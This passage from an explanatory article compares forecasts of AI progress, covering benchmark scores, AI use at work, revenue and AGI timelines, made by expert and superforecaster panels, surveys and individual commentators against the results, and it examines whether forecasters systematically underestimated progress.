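A reader of that post objected that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate therefore runs from about 15% to 58%. The panel's forecast for 2026 is just below that range, so it was probably too low, but GPT-5.2 may have reached the 2030 figure by chance. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

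Forecasts of how much people use AI at work were closer. Most of the panel expected generative AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. Part of this error came from the survey, which gave the current level as 2%, based on an early draft of an economics paper. A later draft implied about 4%. The XPT's forecasts of computing prices had a similar problem because forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article.

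### How the panel's timelines changed

LEAP's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, a commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, both groups gave a median probability of 80% that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

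Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Including it gives the experts roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their overall median is about 2057. The superforecasters' forecast becomes about 40% by 2047. In the XPT, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and experts gave 45.5%. The experts in the two projects gave similar probabilities, while LEAP's superforecasters gave much higher ones than the XPT's. The definitions and many of the people differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind.

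The institute didn't report an earlier LEAP date for AGI to compare with these, but it repeated a question from its first survey about AI's impact by 2040. Panel members compared AI with past technologies on a ten-point scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

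The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 points, because the superforecasters' average rose more. Most people changed little, and 11% lowered their forecast by more than a point. The survey doesn't show why the averages rose, but nine months of AI progress would be an obvious reason, and that progress seems to have narrowed the gap more than the XPT's debates did.

Superforecasters also expected faster progress than experts on METR's time-horizon test, which tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. At an 80% success rate, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. Experts expected the record to reach 8 hours in 2030, while superforecasters expected this in 2028.

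The experts' forecasts imply a sudden slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year requires the time horizon to double about every seven months:

8.4 months / log₂(3.4/1.5) ≈ 7.1 months

To go from 3.4 to 8 hours over the next four years, the time horizon would need to double only about every three years. The XPT superforecasters had made a similar assumption about spending on training runs. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. AI had therefore almost reached both groups' end-of-year forecasts with more than seven months left.

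### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared many of these forecasts with results. He started with the numbers in his March 2025 article about whether AGI would arrive by 2030. He then looked at his own forecasts as a LEAP panel member and those of the panel's experts, superforecasters and members of the public. He also considered a survey of AI researchers, predictions by AI company leaders, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress.

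Todd's review was informal, without a random sample of forecasts or a common scoring rule. He mostly compared central forecasts with the latest results. For his own LEAP forecasts, he also checked whether the results fell within his stated range. Three did, and AI progressed faster than he expected on the other two.

Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggested that when a leader predicted something in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

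Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find. By October, a forecast of December's record score could already have proved too low, but it couldn't yet have proved too high because the record could still rise. Similarly, his own forecast of $225 billion in annualised revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be an overestimate, but it couldn't be counted as one before the year was over. This bias doesn't explain the FrontierMath result, though, because AI had already passed the experts' forecast for 2030.

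The evidence for his ranking of experts above superforecasters is weaker. The two groups gave similar answers to most LEAP questions, and on the METR test the superforecasters' forecast for 2026 was slightly higher than the experts'. AI researchers also made one of the largest errors he describes. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

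Todd blames some of his own errors on expecting benchmark scores to rise by a constant amount when they were growing exponentially. If a score doubles every six months, it goes from 2% to 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees it rise two points in the first six months and assumes it will keep rising at that rate expects 10%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but this mistake can produce very low forecasts for new and difficult tests. It may also have affected the Hypermind contestants, who were forecasting from a MATH score of 6.9%.

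### When forecasters expected too much

The best counterexample is an AI Digest survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts and the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
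| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were very accurate on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They overestimated public concern about technology and underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey gave them a figure for OpenAI's revenue that was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a newer figure would have removed only a small part of the error.

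Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Many had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X, so they were very different from a typical group of superforecasters. Their results show that people could forecast benchmark scores well a year ahead, at least in 2025. It's harder to say whether this took skill, since people who expect rapid progress will do well whenever progress is rapid.

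Survey respondents who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, who did slightly better, but not by a statistically significant margin. As in the XPT, accuracy over a year or two did little to show whose long-run view to trust.

*AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the record would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the record reached only 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026.

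Some individual predictions for 2025 were also too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and grades it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance to one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution about nine months after the deadline, so this forecast looks much closer than the researchers' median of 2054.

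These counterexamples show that forecasters do not always underestimate AI. But the overestimates on benchmarks were fairly small, while some of the underestimates were off by several years. The other clear overestimates were about public opinion and adversarial CIFAR-10, a robustness test. Neither measures how well AI does difficult intellectual work, where forecasters made their largest errors.

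### How much the exercises overlap

Forecasters erred in the same direction on a paid contest platform, in a debating tournament and in a monthly survey, when predicting from ten months to five years ahead. A single format or reward scheme is therefore unlikely to have caused the error.

The ranking of the groups is less consistent across exercises. The XPT's AI specialists did better than its superforecasters on all four resolved AI questions. On LEAP, the experts were at first only slightly more optimistic than the superforecasters, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters gave earlier dates for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks. Steinhardt thought in 2022 that a typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind contestants.

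The exercises also don't provide independent evidence. Hypermind and the XPT both used the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and at least one person took part in both exercises. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT and LEAP, and recruited superforecasters for both from the same small community. Much of Todd's evidence consists of LEAP forecasts, including his own. LEAP, Todd's comparison and the AI Digest survey all include FrontierMath.

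LEAP may eventually provide a better test. Murphy and colleagues plan to continue it for at least three years and to repeat questions from the second year on. With hundreds of experts answering both short-range and long-range questions, the institute could check whether those who forecast AI progress most accurately also expect AGI sooner. The XPT had too few respondents to check this.
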